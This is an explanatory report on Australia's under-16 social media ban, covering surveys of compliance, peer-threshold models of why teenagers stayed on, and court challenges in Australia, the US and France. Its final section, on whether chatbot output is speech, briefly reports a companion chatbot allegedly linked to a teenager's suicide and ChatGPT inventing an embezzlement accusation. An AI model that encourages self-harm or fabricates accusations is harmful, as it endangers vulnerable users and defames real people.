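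Neither study found that children had turned to AI chatbots instead. eSafety asked how often children used chatbots, assistants and companions, and found no significant change. Barnes and colleagues asked specifically about AI companions. Across the age groups, 23% to 40% of participants said they had spent less time with them since the ban, while 8% to 12% said they had spent more. It is not obvious why a social media ban would reduce the use of AI companions, and people's own estimates of how their habits have changed are not very reliable. Most children kept their social media, so they had little reason to look for a replacement. The first three months are therefore poor evidence of what children would do if platforms really shut them out.

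### Mental health and wellbeing

The evaluation found no significant change in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, psychological distress or wellbeing. Sports, arts and time with friends and family stayed about the same. Parents thought their children were somewhat less bothered when they could not go online, but neither parents nor children reported an improvement in other signs of problematic use, such as going without sleep to stay online.

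Fewer children reported being affected by the ban than had expected to be. Before it began, 43.8% thought it would affect them negatively and 19.3% expected to benefit. Three months in, 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one, while 65.4% said it had made no difference. Some missed contact with friends, while others felt relieved. One child told eSafety that the ban "took the pressure off having what everyone else has".

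Too few children stopped using the platforms for an effect on mental health to be visible, so these results do not show that social media is harmless or that a ban cannot help. Suppose, generously, that the whole difference between heavy and light users that Vijayakumar and colleagues found in Melbourne is causal. Six in every 100 heavy users would then avoid high depressive symptoms by becoming light users. Suppose also that the ban turned 3 in every 100 children from heavy users into light ones, the same share that went from having an account to not using the platforms at all. The ban would then have prevented high symptoms in about 0.2 of every 100 children, or one or two in a sample of 803. Even if all 13 in 100 who lost their accounts had become light users, the number would be about six. A survey of this size could not distinguish that from chance, and the Melbourne study measured symptoms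 after a year, not three months.

Once it has larger samples, eSafety plans to compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them, but the two groups probably differed before the ban. Children who gave their real birthdate were more likely to lose an account, as were children whose parents closed it for them. If those children turn out to be happier, the reason could be their honesty or their parents rather than losing the app. Age checks also don't wrongly pass 14-year-olds at random. Those who look older are more likely to pass, and they may be further into puberty, which also affects mental health.

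The other two studies do not fill this gap, because the *BMJ* paper reports on social media use rather than mental health, and the published account of the *JAMA Pediatrics* study covers accounts and daily use. The University of New South Wales and the Black Dog Institute, a mental health research centre, are running a study designed for the purpose. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for four rounds of data collection on young adolescents' mental health, wellbeing and cognition. The study should better separate earlier differences between children from later ones, but it also depends on the ban changing how much time many of them spend on social media.

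### Slow cultural change, or a test that has not started

The government defended the ban on the day the evaluation came out, comparing it to minimum drinking age laws (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). Inman Grant had made a similar argument in January. She said that speed limits don't fail just because some people speed, and that the ban's success should be measured by less harm and by "re-setting cultural norms", with an impact that is likely to be "generational". On this view, having today's 8-year-olds grow up expecting to wait matters more than getting a 15-year-old with four years on Instagram to give it up.

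There is some early evidence for this view. The share of children in the evaluation who thought most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% before the ban to 74.0% three months later. The share who thought children without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and the share of parents who had felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. These changes matter because children often join when everybody else has. But beliefs about social media changed more than its use did, and eSafety warns that the changes in belief may reflect months of news coverage rather than friends leaving the apps. Parents were also just as worried as before that their own child would be left out.

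The comparison with speed limits is not entirely convincing. Most drivers stay near the limit and can expect a fine if they don't, whereas most Australian children with accounts kept them and face no fines. It is also difficult to see what result could count against a policy whose benefits will take a generation to arrive. Still, public health researchers don't regard the argument about delayed benefits as an excuse. Barnes and colleagues think the full effects may take a decade to appear, and that the ban may work best for children under about 8 who have not started using social media.

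The regulator, eSafety, has a second explanation, that the ban has not yet been properly tested. According to its evaluation, platforms must first remove underage accounts and stop new ones, then children spend less time on the platforms, and only after that does their wellbeing improve. The first step had not happened by April, so in eSafety's words "the conditions for change haven't been created". Since eSafety enforces the law it is evaluating, it has an interest in blaming the platforms rather than the policy. However, its academic partner and advisory group reviewed the report, and children's answers support its explanation. Half of those who still had an account said that at least one platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

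But the law works only through the platforms, so if they enforce it poorly, that is a result of the policy as well as an excuse for its limited effect. A government deciding whether to copy Australia needs to know what such a law achieves when reluctant companies carry it out. In the first few months, it achieved a modest drop in accounts and a small drop in use. There is no data yet on whether a well-enforced ban would improve children's lives.

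The next results should be more useful. eSafety surveyed the children again in June and July 2026, with more questions about online harms, but does not seem to have published the findings. Its twelve-month survey is due in November and December, the same season as the first, so comparing the two will not mix holidays with school terms. Barnes and colleagues also planned a follow-up for December. The best test of the generational argument will come at the end of 2027, when children who were 11 at the start of the ban turn 13 and eSafety can compare them with the 13-year-olds it surveyed in 2025. If just as many have accounts, it will be much harder to argue that the norm is changing.

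## Why most Australian teenagers stayed on

eSafety blames the ban's small effect on platforms that did too little. A team led from the University of Chicago offers a second explanation: most teenagers stayed because their friends did. The team's lead author, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn, also worked on the collective trap experiment, and the co-authors include the psychologist Angela Duckworth and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, estimate that about a quarter of 14- and 15-year-olds were keeping to the ban four months after it began, and about 5% two months later. The April version of the paper had a blunter title, *Why Bans Fail*, and some of its estimates have since changed.

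### Counting the teenagers who left

The team surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 between 8 March and 6 April 2026, recruiting them through Youth Insight, an online panel of young people. The ban applied to the 228 who were 14 or 15. The team also surveyed 300 American teenagers, and in April it asked another 328 Australians what would make them leave.

According to the April version, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, 63.8% of the 14- and 15-year-olds had used at least one of the ten restricted platforms in the past week, against 87.1% of the 16- to 18-year-olds. If the younger group would have matched the older one without the ban, the share who stayed off because of it is:

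1 − 63.8 / 87.1 ≈ 27%

The team calls this the compliance rate, although the law places no obligations on teenagers. The survey question also covered any use, including watching YouTube without an account, which is legal. So the rate is the share of teenagers who stayed off all ten platforms, a much stricter test than giving up their accounts.

The estimate also depends on the comparison group. Use rises with age, from 81% at 16 to 91% at 18, so older teenagers may be a poor guide to what 14-year-olds would have done. Compliance would be about 21% if the comparison group were only the 16-year-olds, and 35% if it were American 14- and 15-year-olds, 97.5% of whom had used one of the platforms. Given the size of the two groups, the original figure could vary from about 19% to 35% by chance alone.

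Teenagers might have hidden their use if they thought it was illegal. To test this, the team asked them to roll a die in private. Anyone who rolled a 1 had to answer yes, anyone who rolled a 6 had to answer no, and everyone else had to tell the truth. This keeps each teenager's true answer private, but the researchers know how many automatic answers to expect and can subtract them. The method gave 64.5%, almost the same as the result from the direct question. The match is some evidence that teenagers answered the direct question honestly, but it isn't conclusive because some people misunderstand such instructions.

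### Penalties, obstacles and friends

A ban could keep teenagers off social media by making them fear a penalty, making access difficult or changing what their friends do. The team found little sign that Australia's ban had done any of these.

Only 22% of the 14- and 15-year-olds said they knew of consequences for under-16s caught using the platforms, though there were none. Another 47% thought that any consequences were for the companies. The law itself was well known, as 86% said they knew which platforms it covered. A later policy brief by Bursztyn and colleagues, which drew on about 2,000 teenagers, found that only about one in ten expected personal consequences.

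Three-quarters also said it was easy or very easy to get around the ban, and 64% had not lost an account. When asked how people their age did it, 57% mentioned lying about their age, 44% a false birthdate on a new account, 42% a parent's or older sibling's account and 30% a VPN. These are the methods teenagers had heard of, not necessarily ones they had used, which helps to explain why the VPN figure is so much higher than in eSafety's survey, where only 7.4% of account holders had used one. About a quarter of those still on the platforms said that a parent, older sibling or other adult had helped them.

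A false birthdate was often enough to get around the ban. *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that testers who had helped design the country's age-check regime opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16, and that nine of the ten platforms never asked them for proof. Reuters spoke to a boy a few weeks short of 13 who had joined Facebook with a birthdate that made him 21, according to IT之家's *澳大利亚全球首创青少年社媒禁令上路一周年，却仍能被假生日绕过* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters report.

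Friends seem to matter more than penalties or obstacles. Among teenagers who thought none of their five closest friends still used the platforms, 15% had used one in the past week, compared with 86% of those who thought all five did. The share didn't rise steadily in between (it was 40% with one such friend and 18% with two), probably because some of the groups were small. The link doesn't prove that friends cause the use, because teenagers choose friends with similar habits, and those who use Snapchat may assume that their friends do too.

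When asked why they still used the platforms, 42% said their friends were there and 27% mentioned fear of missing out. In all, 52% gave at least one social reason. The rest chose only answers such as boredom, habit or following creators. Friends are a better explanation for staying on Snapchat than on YouTube, which a child can enjoy alone.

Teenagers who had stopped using social media felt less pressure to check their phones and reported spending more time in person with friends and family. They also felt more bored and found it harder to keep up with what their friends were doing, as one would expect when a few people leave and most stay.

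### How a group tips one way or the other

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described collective behaviour in terms of thresholds. The team applies this idea to the ban, where a teenager's compliance threshold is the share of peers who must leave before that teenager will.

Suppose ten friends all have accounts. Each one stays off social media this week if at least a certain number of the ten were off last week. These thresholds are 0, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 9. The friend with a threshold of 0 stays off whatever the others do, perhaps because of strict parents.

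Suppose the ban gets three of them off at first. Only two have a threshold of three or lower, so only two stay off the following week. Only one has a threshold of two or lower, so the week after that only one is left. Other starting points give these results:

| Off in week 1 | Off in week 2 | Off in week 3 | Off in week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

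If the ban gets six of the ten friends off social media, they drift back until only one is off. If it gets seven off, the rest follow until all ten are off, so seven is this group's tipping point. One and ten are its self-sustaining levels because, at each, the number of friends who are off equals the number willing to be off.

The average threshold isn't enough to predict how many members of a group will leave. If ten friends had thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first friend's departure would be enough for the second to leave, those two departures would be enough for the third, and eventually all ten would leave. If the second friend's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first would leave, even though the average would be 4.6 instead of 4.5.

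### What Australian teenagers said it would take

In the April survey, the team asked teenagers how many people out of 100 would have to stop using social media before they stopped too. The study's headline figure for those under the ban is an average of 68, which comes from a version of the question about "a typical person your age". When teenagers answered for themselves, the average was 62 or 63, depending on whether the question mentioned people their age, their school grade or their whole school. The updated study gives about 66.

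The team then worked out what share of teenagers would have their threshold met at each possible level of compliance. At 27% compliance, that share was below 27%, so compliance should fall. The two were equal only at about 15%, the level at which compliance would hold steady.

A simpler calculation gives much the same result. The team asked those who had stopped what they would do if only a third of people their age had stopped. About 42% said they would eventually go back. If they did, the compliance rate would fall from 27% to just under 16%.

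The 15% estimate is rough because it is based on the answers of 129 teenagers. It ranges from 15% to 28% depending on how the question is worded, and falls to 9% if 16- to 18-year-olds are included. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary gives 18%, and the team's later policy brief puts it in the low single digits. If 28% were right, the ban would already have been stable in April.

The team's data don't support treating two-thirds as a tipping point, nor Sunstein's remark to the Harvard Gazette that "things would tip if three-quarters were off". At least half of the teenagers thought a typical person would stop only if 80% or more of their peers did. So if two-thirds were off, no more than half would be content to stay off, and compliance would fall again. Unlike the ten friends, Australian teenagers seem to have no high level of compliance that would sustain itself. Getting two-thirds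 of them off would work only if the platforms kept those who wanted to return from doing so, or if teenagers came to need fewer of their peers to stop.

### The fall to 6%

Christopher Roth and Filip Milojević surveyed 792 teenagers in June, including 423 who had taken part in the spring. According to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*, the share of 14- and 15-year-olds who had used a restricted platform in the past week rose from 64% to 92%, and compliance fell from 27% to 6%. Compliance also fell sharply among 93 teenagers who answered both times, so a change in who took the survey can't explain the whole fall.

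Half of the teenagers said they had at first left at least one platform and then returned, and 63% said more of their friends were using social media than a month earlier. In April, those who had stopped using social media believed on average that 45% of their peers had too, well above the true figure. Roth thinks they complied because they expected others to, not because the law convinced them.

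The model correctly predicted a fall, which is evidence in its favour. It was less accurate about the level, since 6% is well below the 15% in the April paper, though close to the "low single digits" in the policy brief. But the fall could also have other causes. Teenagers learn workarounds from one another, and a child who lost an account in December may have opened a new one by June.

Part of the change may come from the survey itself. If the team calculated the June figure the same way, 92% use and 6% compliance imply that about 98% of 16- to 18-year-olds were using the platforms, up from 87% in the spring. The ban doesn't cover them, so something else must have raised their reported use by about 11 points, and it may have raised the younger teenagers' reported use too. But reported use rose much more among 14- and 15-year-olds, by 28 points.

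The 6% also doesn't mean that 94% had accounts. In the *JAMA Pediatrics* study that Xinhua reported, 23% of teenagers of the same age had neither kept nor opened an account by July. Both results could be right, because many of that 23% probably watched YouTube without logging in.

All of these surveys rely on teenagers' own accounts, but measurements from phones point the same way. CNA's *Social media use on the rise among Australian under-16s despite ban* (2026) reports data from the parental-control app Qustodio showing that use of TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat rose among both 10- to 12-year-olds and 13- to 15-year-olds. Families that install such an app are not typical, but they are probably stricter than average.

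The thresholds are weaker evidence than the figures on use, because few people know exactly how many friends would have to leave before they left too. The main survey's sample was also geographically uneven, with almost half of its 14- and 15-year-olds living in New South Wales and only 6% in Queensland, which has about a fifth of Australia's population. The researchers cite a survey of 1,050 children in the Molly Rose Foundation's *Australia’s social media ban* (2026) as independent support, but the charity recruited from the same panel, so any bias in who joins it would affect both surveys.

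Two of the study's authors also own shares in Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media. Bursztyn is its founder and chief executive, and Duckworth is a scientific adviser. Nomo played no part in the study, but a finding that teenagers need to leave social media together suits its business.

### Why smoking went the other way

Well-connected groups of Americans tended to quit smoking together, and those who carried on drifted to the edges of their social circles. People of higher status also tended to quit first, which made smoking less attractive to everyone else. Decades of taxes and public campaigns against smoking helped too.

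Australian teenagers seem to see things the other way round. In the April study, 44% thought that those who kept to the ban were less popular than those who didn't, 51% saw no difference and 5% thought they were more popular. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, those still on the platforms had an average of 366 Instagram followers in the updated figures, against 201 for the others. The follower counts are weak evidence of popularity, because someone who leaves Instagram, or was never very active there, will have fewer followers.

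Popularity matters in the model because some departures have more influence than others. Suppose the friend with a threshold of 0 is the most popular of the ten, and the others react to this friend's absence as they would to four ordinary friends leaving. The friend with a threshold of 3 then leaves, which raises the count to the equivalent of five. The friends with thresholds of 5 and 6 leave in turn, and the rest follow, even though the thresholds are the same as before. If the others hardly notice the first friend's absence, nobody else leaves.

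Minimum drinking ages are easier to enforce and to obey than the social media ban. A shopkeeper can refuse to sell a teenager beer, and a teenager who doesn't drink can still talk to friends the next day. This weakens the government's preferred comparison, in which many teenagers can break the ban, as many break drinking laws, without anyone calling it a failure.

The researchers accept that the law could change attitudes slowly, as ministers and eSafety hope. They doubt that teenagers just haven't noticed their friends leaving, because 14- and 15-year-olds guessed on average that 30% of their peers had stopped, close to the 27% the team measured. Children who reach 13 without ever having had an account may need less persuading to stay off, depending on whether they follow friends of the same age or older teenagers who can use the platforms openly. Smoking also took decades to decline, so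 one year is too short to judge a change in culture. But the Qustodio data on 10- to 12-year-olds are a bad early sign, because the ban is supposed to change that generation's habits.

### Remedies that work through friends

**Stricter platform checks** are the most direct remedy, and the team says its prediction of falling compliance assumes no such checks. A platform that removes a child's account and blocks a new one doesn't need to persuade the child to comply. Wells told Reuters that companies had become more active in removing underage accounts since the maximum fine was raised after the June survey. Meta's removals since June are consistent with this. The team warns that even strict checks may achieve little if the most popular teenagers get past them.

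**A limit by school grade** would cover a whole class at once. In the April survey, 14-year-olds said about one in ten of their classmates was 16 or older, while 15-year-olds said almost four in ten were. Use of the restricted platforms also rose between those ages, from 57% to 68%, although 15-year-olds might use them more anyway. But no age check reveals what grade someone is in. A government could come close by letting everyone born in the same school year join on the same day. Checking this would take only a date of birth, but face scans can't estimate a birthday that precisely.

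Time caps would let teenagers keep in touch with friends and would target heavy use, where the evidence of harm is stronger. Among under-16s, 72% said they would rather have an app that limits their use than the ban. This shows that a cap would be less unpopular than the ban, but not that it would work, and most teenagers would presumably choose the milder of any two rules. A cap set by law would also need the same age checks as a ban, because a 14-year-old with an adult's account would not be capped. Cutting down, like leaving, is easier when friends do it too.

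Incentives could include cash, vouchers or concert tickets for teenagers who stay off social media, or tax credits for their parents. Sunstein thinks small, symbolic rewards might have an effect, but admits that nobody knows. Someone would have to verify that the teenager wasn't using a brother's account, and some of the rewards would go to teenagers who would have stayed off anyway.

Campaigns would try to make staying off social media look normal, or even cool. Sunstein suggests that popular teenagers could say they are happier without it, and that telling people about an emerging norm can help bring it about. But this only works if the norm is emerging. With compliance at 6%, telling teenagers honestly how many have left would encourage the rest to stay. Campaigns would do better to focus on schools or friendship groups where many have already agreed to leave.

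The team also recommends giving teenagers somewhere else to meet, such as after-school activities that many of them attend together. This is probably the slowest and most expensive proposal, but it would help with the boredom and loss of contact with friends that those who had left complained about. It would also be worth doing even without a ban.

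## Free speech and children's rights in the courts

Courts reviewing age limits for social media usually accept that governments may protect children. They then ask whether the law restricts more communication than that aim justifies, rather than whether the limit is a good idea. By December 2026, judges had reached different answers. France's Constitutional Council struck down a ban for under-15s in August, while a US appeals court let Florida and Georgia enforce their laws in October. Australia's High Court has heard two challenges to the original ban but has not yet ruled.

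### Australia's implied freedom of political communication

Australia's constitution has no general guarantee of free speech. But it requires voters to choose their members of parliament, and in the 1990s the High Court reasoned that they cannot do this properly if Parliament can cut off political discussion. The court therefore found an implied freedom of political discussion, which limits the laws Parliament can pass but gives nobody a personal right to speak. So the judges are asking whether taking Instagram away from a 15-year-old does unjustified damage to political discussion. Fifteen-year-olds cannot vote, but they can argue with people who do, and they will be voters within about three years.

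The challengers are Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group. The group first sued alongside two 15-year-olds, who left over concerns that they could have to pay legal costs if the case failed, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). Without them, the group has to show that it is entitled to sue. It bases this entitlement on having members under 16 and on its stated aim of defending young people's expression, according to the High Court of Australia's case page for *The Digital Freedom Project Incorporated & Ors v The Commonwealth of Australia*.

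The two sides agree on quite a lot. The government accepts that the ban burdens political communication, as Sinha reported in *Reddit's court challenge sees Australian government defend teen social media ban* (2026), and Reddit accepts the aim of reducing harm to children. What remains is whether the law is proportionate. Carson and Stone (2026), in *Australia's under-16 social media ban is popular with parents*, break this into three questions:

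1. Is the ban reasonably effective?
2. Was there a less restrictive way to achieve the same aim?
3. Does the importance of protecting children outweigh the burden on political communication?

The judges may not follow these steps exactly. A majority signalled in 2025 that the court need not use the three-part test in every case, and one justice questioned whether the implied freedom is legitimate, according to LSJ's *Recapping 2025 uncertainty and contention afflicts the implied freedom doctrine*.

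At the hearing on 3 and 4 November 2026, Reddit's lawyer, Perry Herzfeld, called the law "inept". AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026) reports the argument that the law prescribes no specific measure for keeping children out and does not address other places where bullying happens, such as gaming websites. He also said that people without an account can still see vast amounts of social media content.

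The government's lawyer, Stephen Lloyd, used the same fact to defend the law, arguing that because under-16s can still view some content without an account, the burden on them is "indirect and modest in extent" (Reuters, *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says govt*, 2026). He also said that the law favours no political viewpoint. Both lawyers have a point, but a child without an account can only watch a politician's video, not reply to it, and replying is a large part of political discussion.

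The ban's poor results also help each side. If most under-16s are still on the platforms, the law has silenced few children but also protected few. Lloyd told the judges that it was unclear whether weak technology or reluctant platforms were to blame, and that the law would contribute to protecting children either way. Lloyd also described the ban's positive effects as proven. That overstates the evidence, since eSafety's own evaluation found no significant change in children's wellbeing.

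According to Associated Press' *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026), another government lawyer, Joanna Davidson, listed risks from the platforms' design: addictive use, poor sleep, depression, anxiety, suicidal thoughts, worse disordered eating and worse ADHD symptoms. The evidence for these risks is uneven. The Melbourne study, for example, had much clearer results on depression than on anxiety or self-harm. Carson and Stone point out that the High Court has no power to investigate such disputes itself.

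Much could therefore depend on the second question. Herzfeld argued that a government worried about particular features "should regulate the features". Three weeks after the hearing, Parliament passed a law of that kind, the Digital Duty of Care, which makes it harder to argue that a milder measure was impractical. But nobody knows yet how well the duty will work, and a challenger's alternative counts only if it is "obvious and compelling".

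Reddit also says that the law should not apply to it, partly because it does not rely on networks of friends. Beck (2025), in *Reddit says it's not a social media platform*, thought the High Court was unlikely to agree. The court's page for the case (High Court of Australia, *Case No. S166/2025*) lists only the constitutional question, so the judges may not consider this argument at all.

The court had not listed a judgment by early December, and its decision will be final. The government seems more likely to win than lose. The Sydney university UTS (2025) noted that the court has upheld other laws that burden political communication, and that focusing on algorithms rather than content gives the government a defensible basis. Carson and Stone suggest that the judges could uphold the ban and leave Parliament to refine it as evidence comes in.

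### Why US courts treat sexual content differently

The First Amendment to the US constitution protects children as well as adults, and it gives each of them a right to sue over. Whether a law survives depends heavily on the level of scrutiny a court applies:

- **Strict scrutiny** applies to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Few laws pass.
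- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content, such as a limit on noise at concerts. The interest only has to be important, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, by seven votes to two. The court refused California's request to treat violent material as unprotected when the buyer is a child, and applied strict scrutiny. The state's studies found a correlation between violent games and aggression but did not establish that the games caused it, and the effects were small and similar to those of cartoons. California had also not restricted other violent media. The evidence on social media and depression is better because it includes randomised trials, but the average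 effects are also small. Herzfeld's complaint about gaming websites resembles the court's complaint about cartoons.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), by contrast, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes websites check ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Since the 1960s, states have been able to keep such material from children even where adults have a right to see it, so turning a 15-year-old away from a pornography site does not violate the child's First Amendment rights. The majority saw the age check as an incidental burden on adults' rights and applied intermediate scrutiny. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny because the law singles out speech by its content.

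A 15-year-old barred from Instagram loses access to much that the First Amendment protects, such as news, religious groups, political arguments and friends' photos. The Supreme Court did not say in *Paxton* that a state can keep all of this from children. *Brown* should therefore be the closer precedent, and in 2025 federal trial judges blocked social media laws in Arkansas, Ohio, Georgia and Florida. NetChoice, a trade group backed by companies including Meta, TikTok and Snap, brought these cases.

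Appeals courts took a different view in 2026. In June, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Ohio. In *Netchoice stories*, a series on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis blame the ruling on a moral panic about social media. They also link it to *Paxton*, a decision they had warned would not stay limited to pornography.

In October the Eleventh Circuit allowed Florida and Georgia to enforce their social media laws. White (2026), in *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law*, reports that a three-judge panel unanimously found that Florida's law probably restricts speech "in a content-neutral manner". The law covers only platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with at least one addictive feature. The judges therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and thought the law would probably pass. A day later the same court lifted the block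 on Georgia's law because NetChoice had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*.

| State | What the law requires | Latest ruling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | No accounts under 14; a parent's consent at 14 and 15 | October 2026: state may enforce the law | White |
| Georgia | Age checks and a parent's consent under 16 | October 2026: block lifted | Law360 |
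| Ohio | A parent's consent under 16 | June 2026: state wins on appeal | Masnick and Gellis |
| Tennessee | A parent's consent under 18 | August 2026: NetChoice may again try to block it | MediaPost |

Tennessee is the exception, but the appeals court there only revived NetChoice's request to block the state's social media law, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026).

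Oddly, the approach in Florida means that a law keeping a 13-year-old away from violent games faces strict scrutiny, while a law keeping the same child away from everything on Instagram faces an easier test. The usual defence is that the First Amendment exists mainly to stop governments from choosing which ideas people hear, and Florida's law does not do that. This defence is more convincing for an adult who can speak elsewhere than for a 13-year-old whose friends all talk in one place.

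Whether a platform's feed is itself speech also matters. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and arrangement of posts under its own standards as expression, but left open whether a feed that responds only to users' clicks is expression too. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit largely refused to block California's restrictions on addictive feeds, but it did block a rule about hiding like counts.

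The Florida and Georgia rulings only decide whether the states can enforce their laws during the lawsuits, and the Florida case now returns to the trial court. NetChoice said in October that it was considering its options. The Supreme Court may also reach a different conclusion. In August 2025, it let Mississippi enforce a similar law during a lawsuit, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

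### France's failed ban and the limits of EU law

A government in the European Union has to satisfy both its own constitution and EU law. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 regulation on online platforms, requires platforms to protect minors, and member states generally cannot add their own duties on the same subject. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms, and the rest answer mainly to the regulator in the country where they are based, which for many US companies is Ireland. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an Austrian law, that a member state cannot impose general obligations on platforms based in another member state.

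Denmark can set a minimum age of 15, but it would have difficulty fining Instagram under a duty like Australia's. Still, under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, platforms should verify users' ages if national law sets a minimum age and respects EU law. The country then sets the age, and European regulators enforce the duty to verify it.

This probably explains why the French bill barred under-15s from accessing social networks instead of telling platforms to keep them out. In July 2026 a member of the French parliament's joint committee, whose report the Sénat published, described having to avoid two legal risks. The bill might breach EU law, on which the Commission had sent a somewhat ambiguous opinion, or a general ban might be disproportionate under the French constitution. The Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, had raised the second concern months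 earlier. An earlier Sénat report quotes its view that a general and absolute ban did not balance children's best interests with their rights and those of their parents.

Two groups of opposition members of parliament took the bill to the Constitutional Council, which can review a law before it takes effect. In Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2026-911 DC du 14 août 2026* (2026), it accepted that protecting children from addiction, isolation, pornography, harassment and fraud can justify limiting their access. But it struck down the ban because of these faults:

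- The ban covered almost any service where users connect and share content, whatever its features, dangers or safeguards. It exempted online encyclopaedias and educational directories, but not messaging apps, games with social functions or forums where people help one another.
- Parents had no way to lift or limit the ban, so nobody would consider a child's age, maturity or family situation.
- Everyone, including adults, would have had to prove their age, and the bill set no conditions or limits for these checks.

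Australia's law would do better on two of these points, because it exempts messaging and games, now covers only services with certain features, and requires platforms to destroy age-check data. But it has the same weakness on parents, because it doesn't let them consent. The Danish proposal, which lets a parent consent once a child is 13, would fit the French reasoning better, but parental consent also brings back the collective trap.

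An EU-wide age limit like the one in the proposed KIDS Act would avoid the problem of national powers because the EU can bind platforms directly. Annabelle Richard, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *French child social media ban ruling unlikely to stop EU action*, doubts that the French decision will deter EU lawmakers. But the limit would still have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects freedom of expression and children's best interests, so opponents could make many of the same arguments in the EU's courts.

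### The right to take part and the right to protection

Many of these cases draw on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified. It gives children the right to seek and share information, express their views and associate with others. Because it also requires governments to protect children from abuse and exploitation and to treat their best interests as a primary consideration, both supporters and opponents of a ban can cite it.

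Opponents argue that under-16s use social media to do most of the things that the Convention protects, such as reading news, organising protests, joining groups and talking to people who share an illness or a language. A ban would also hurt some of them more than others. A popular 14-year-old who has their friends' phone numbers may hardly notice it, while a gay teenager in a small town may lose the only people they can talk to openly.

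Courts have no easy way to protect an isolated teenager whose parents disapprove of their sexuality. The French judges wanted parents to be able to make exceptions, but these parents are unlikely to make one. Platforms can't assess who is isolated, and asking teenagers to prove it would be worse than the ban. Exempting particular services, such as moderated support forums, seems more promising, although somebody has to decide which ones qualify.

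Supporters reply that children also have a right to protection. Anika Wells said outside the High Court that the government was defending a child's right "to be free from harm". The Convention allows limits on expression where necessary for public health or to protect other people's rights. Teenagers can use their freedom to post to harass others, and a child who is afraid to log in has little freedom of expression. Supporters can add that under-16s can still use messaging apps, watch the news and meet in person.

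Still, a right to be free from harm could by itself justify almost any restriction, because almost anything a teenager does carries some risk. The word "necessary" limits that right, which brings back the question of proportionality. Children's other rights count against a ban if safer design would protect them nearly as well, but a ban is easier to justify if platforms would evade or ignore design rules. Renee Jones, whose son Noah was one of the first teenagers to join the Australian case, said she was "fiercely afraid" of social media but still opposed the law, because young people have to learn to recognise its dangers.

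### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Courts have readily treated teenagers' Instagram posts as speech, but whether a chatbot's output counts is less clear. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, considered the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of the AI companion app Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that users have a right to receive its chatbots' words, much as they have a right to watch films or play video games.

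Conway let most of the case continue and was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. But she let the company rely on its users' First Amendment rights, and she did not rule that chatbot output can never be speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, which made it easier for Garcia to sue over defects. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

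The best argument for protecting chatbot output as speech is that listeners have a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, without asking whether the foreign governments that sent it had any rights. A teenager who asks a chatbot about contraception or a war is also seeking information, whoever or whatever wrote the answer. Developers also make choices about what their models will output, somewhat as an editor does.

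The counterargument is that nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words or knew about them before the user did. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether a platform that hands its decisions to AI is still expressing anything of its own. Treating chatbot output as fully protected speech would also make it harder to hold a company responsible when its chatbot encourages a child's suicide.

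Courts can treat the output as speech under other legal rules without settling the constitutional question. Two days before Conway's decision, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in a case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host, after ChatGPT made up an accusation that he had embezzled money. The court applied ordinary defamation law, including the protections for speakers that the First Amendment requires.

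The answer will matter a great deal if a company challenges a state law on chatbots. If the output is not speech, a minimum age for AI companions would probably need only a rational basis, the easiest test to pass. If it is speech, the state's chances would depend on how it wrote the law:

- A ban on sexual conversations with minors is closest to *Paxton*, at least where the material is obscene for minors.
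- A limit based on features, such as memory or messages that urge a user to come back, resembles Florida's social media law.
- A rule against discussing certain subjects, such as suicide, targets content and would probably face strict scrutiny, although preventing suicide is about as compelling an interest as a state can have.
- An age limit for every chatbot would be the hardest to defend, because it would also keep children from ordinary information.

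Australian courts might not need to decide whether a chatbot counts as a speaker. The implied freedom of political communication protects the flow of that communication to voters, not the rights of a speaker, so a law that stopped people from asking a chatbot about an election could burden the freedom either way.

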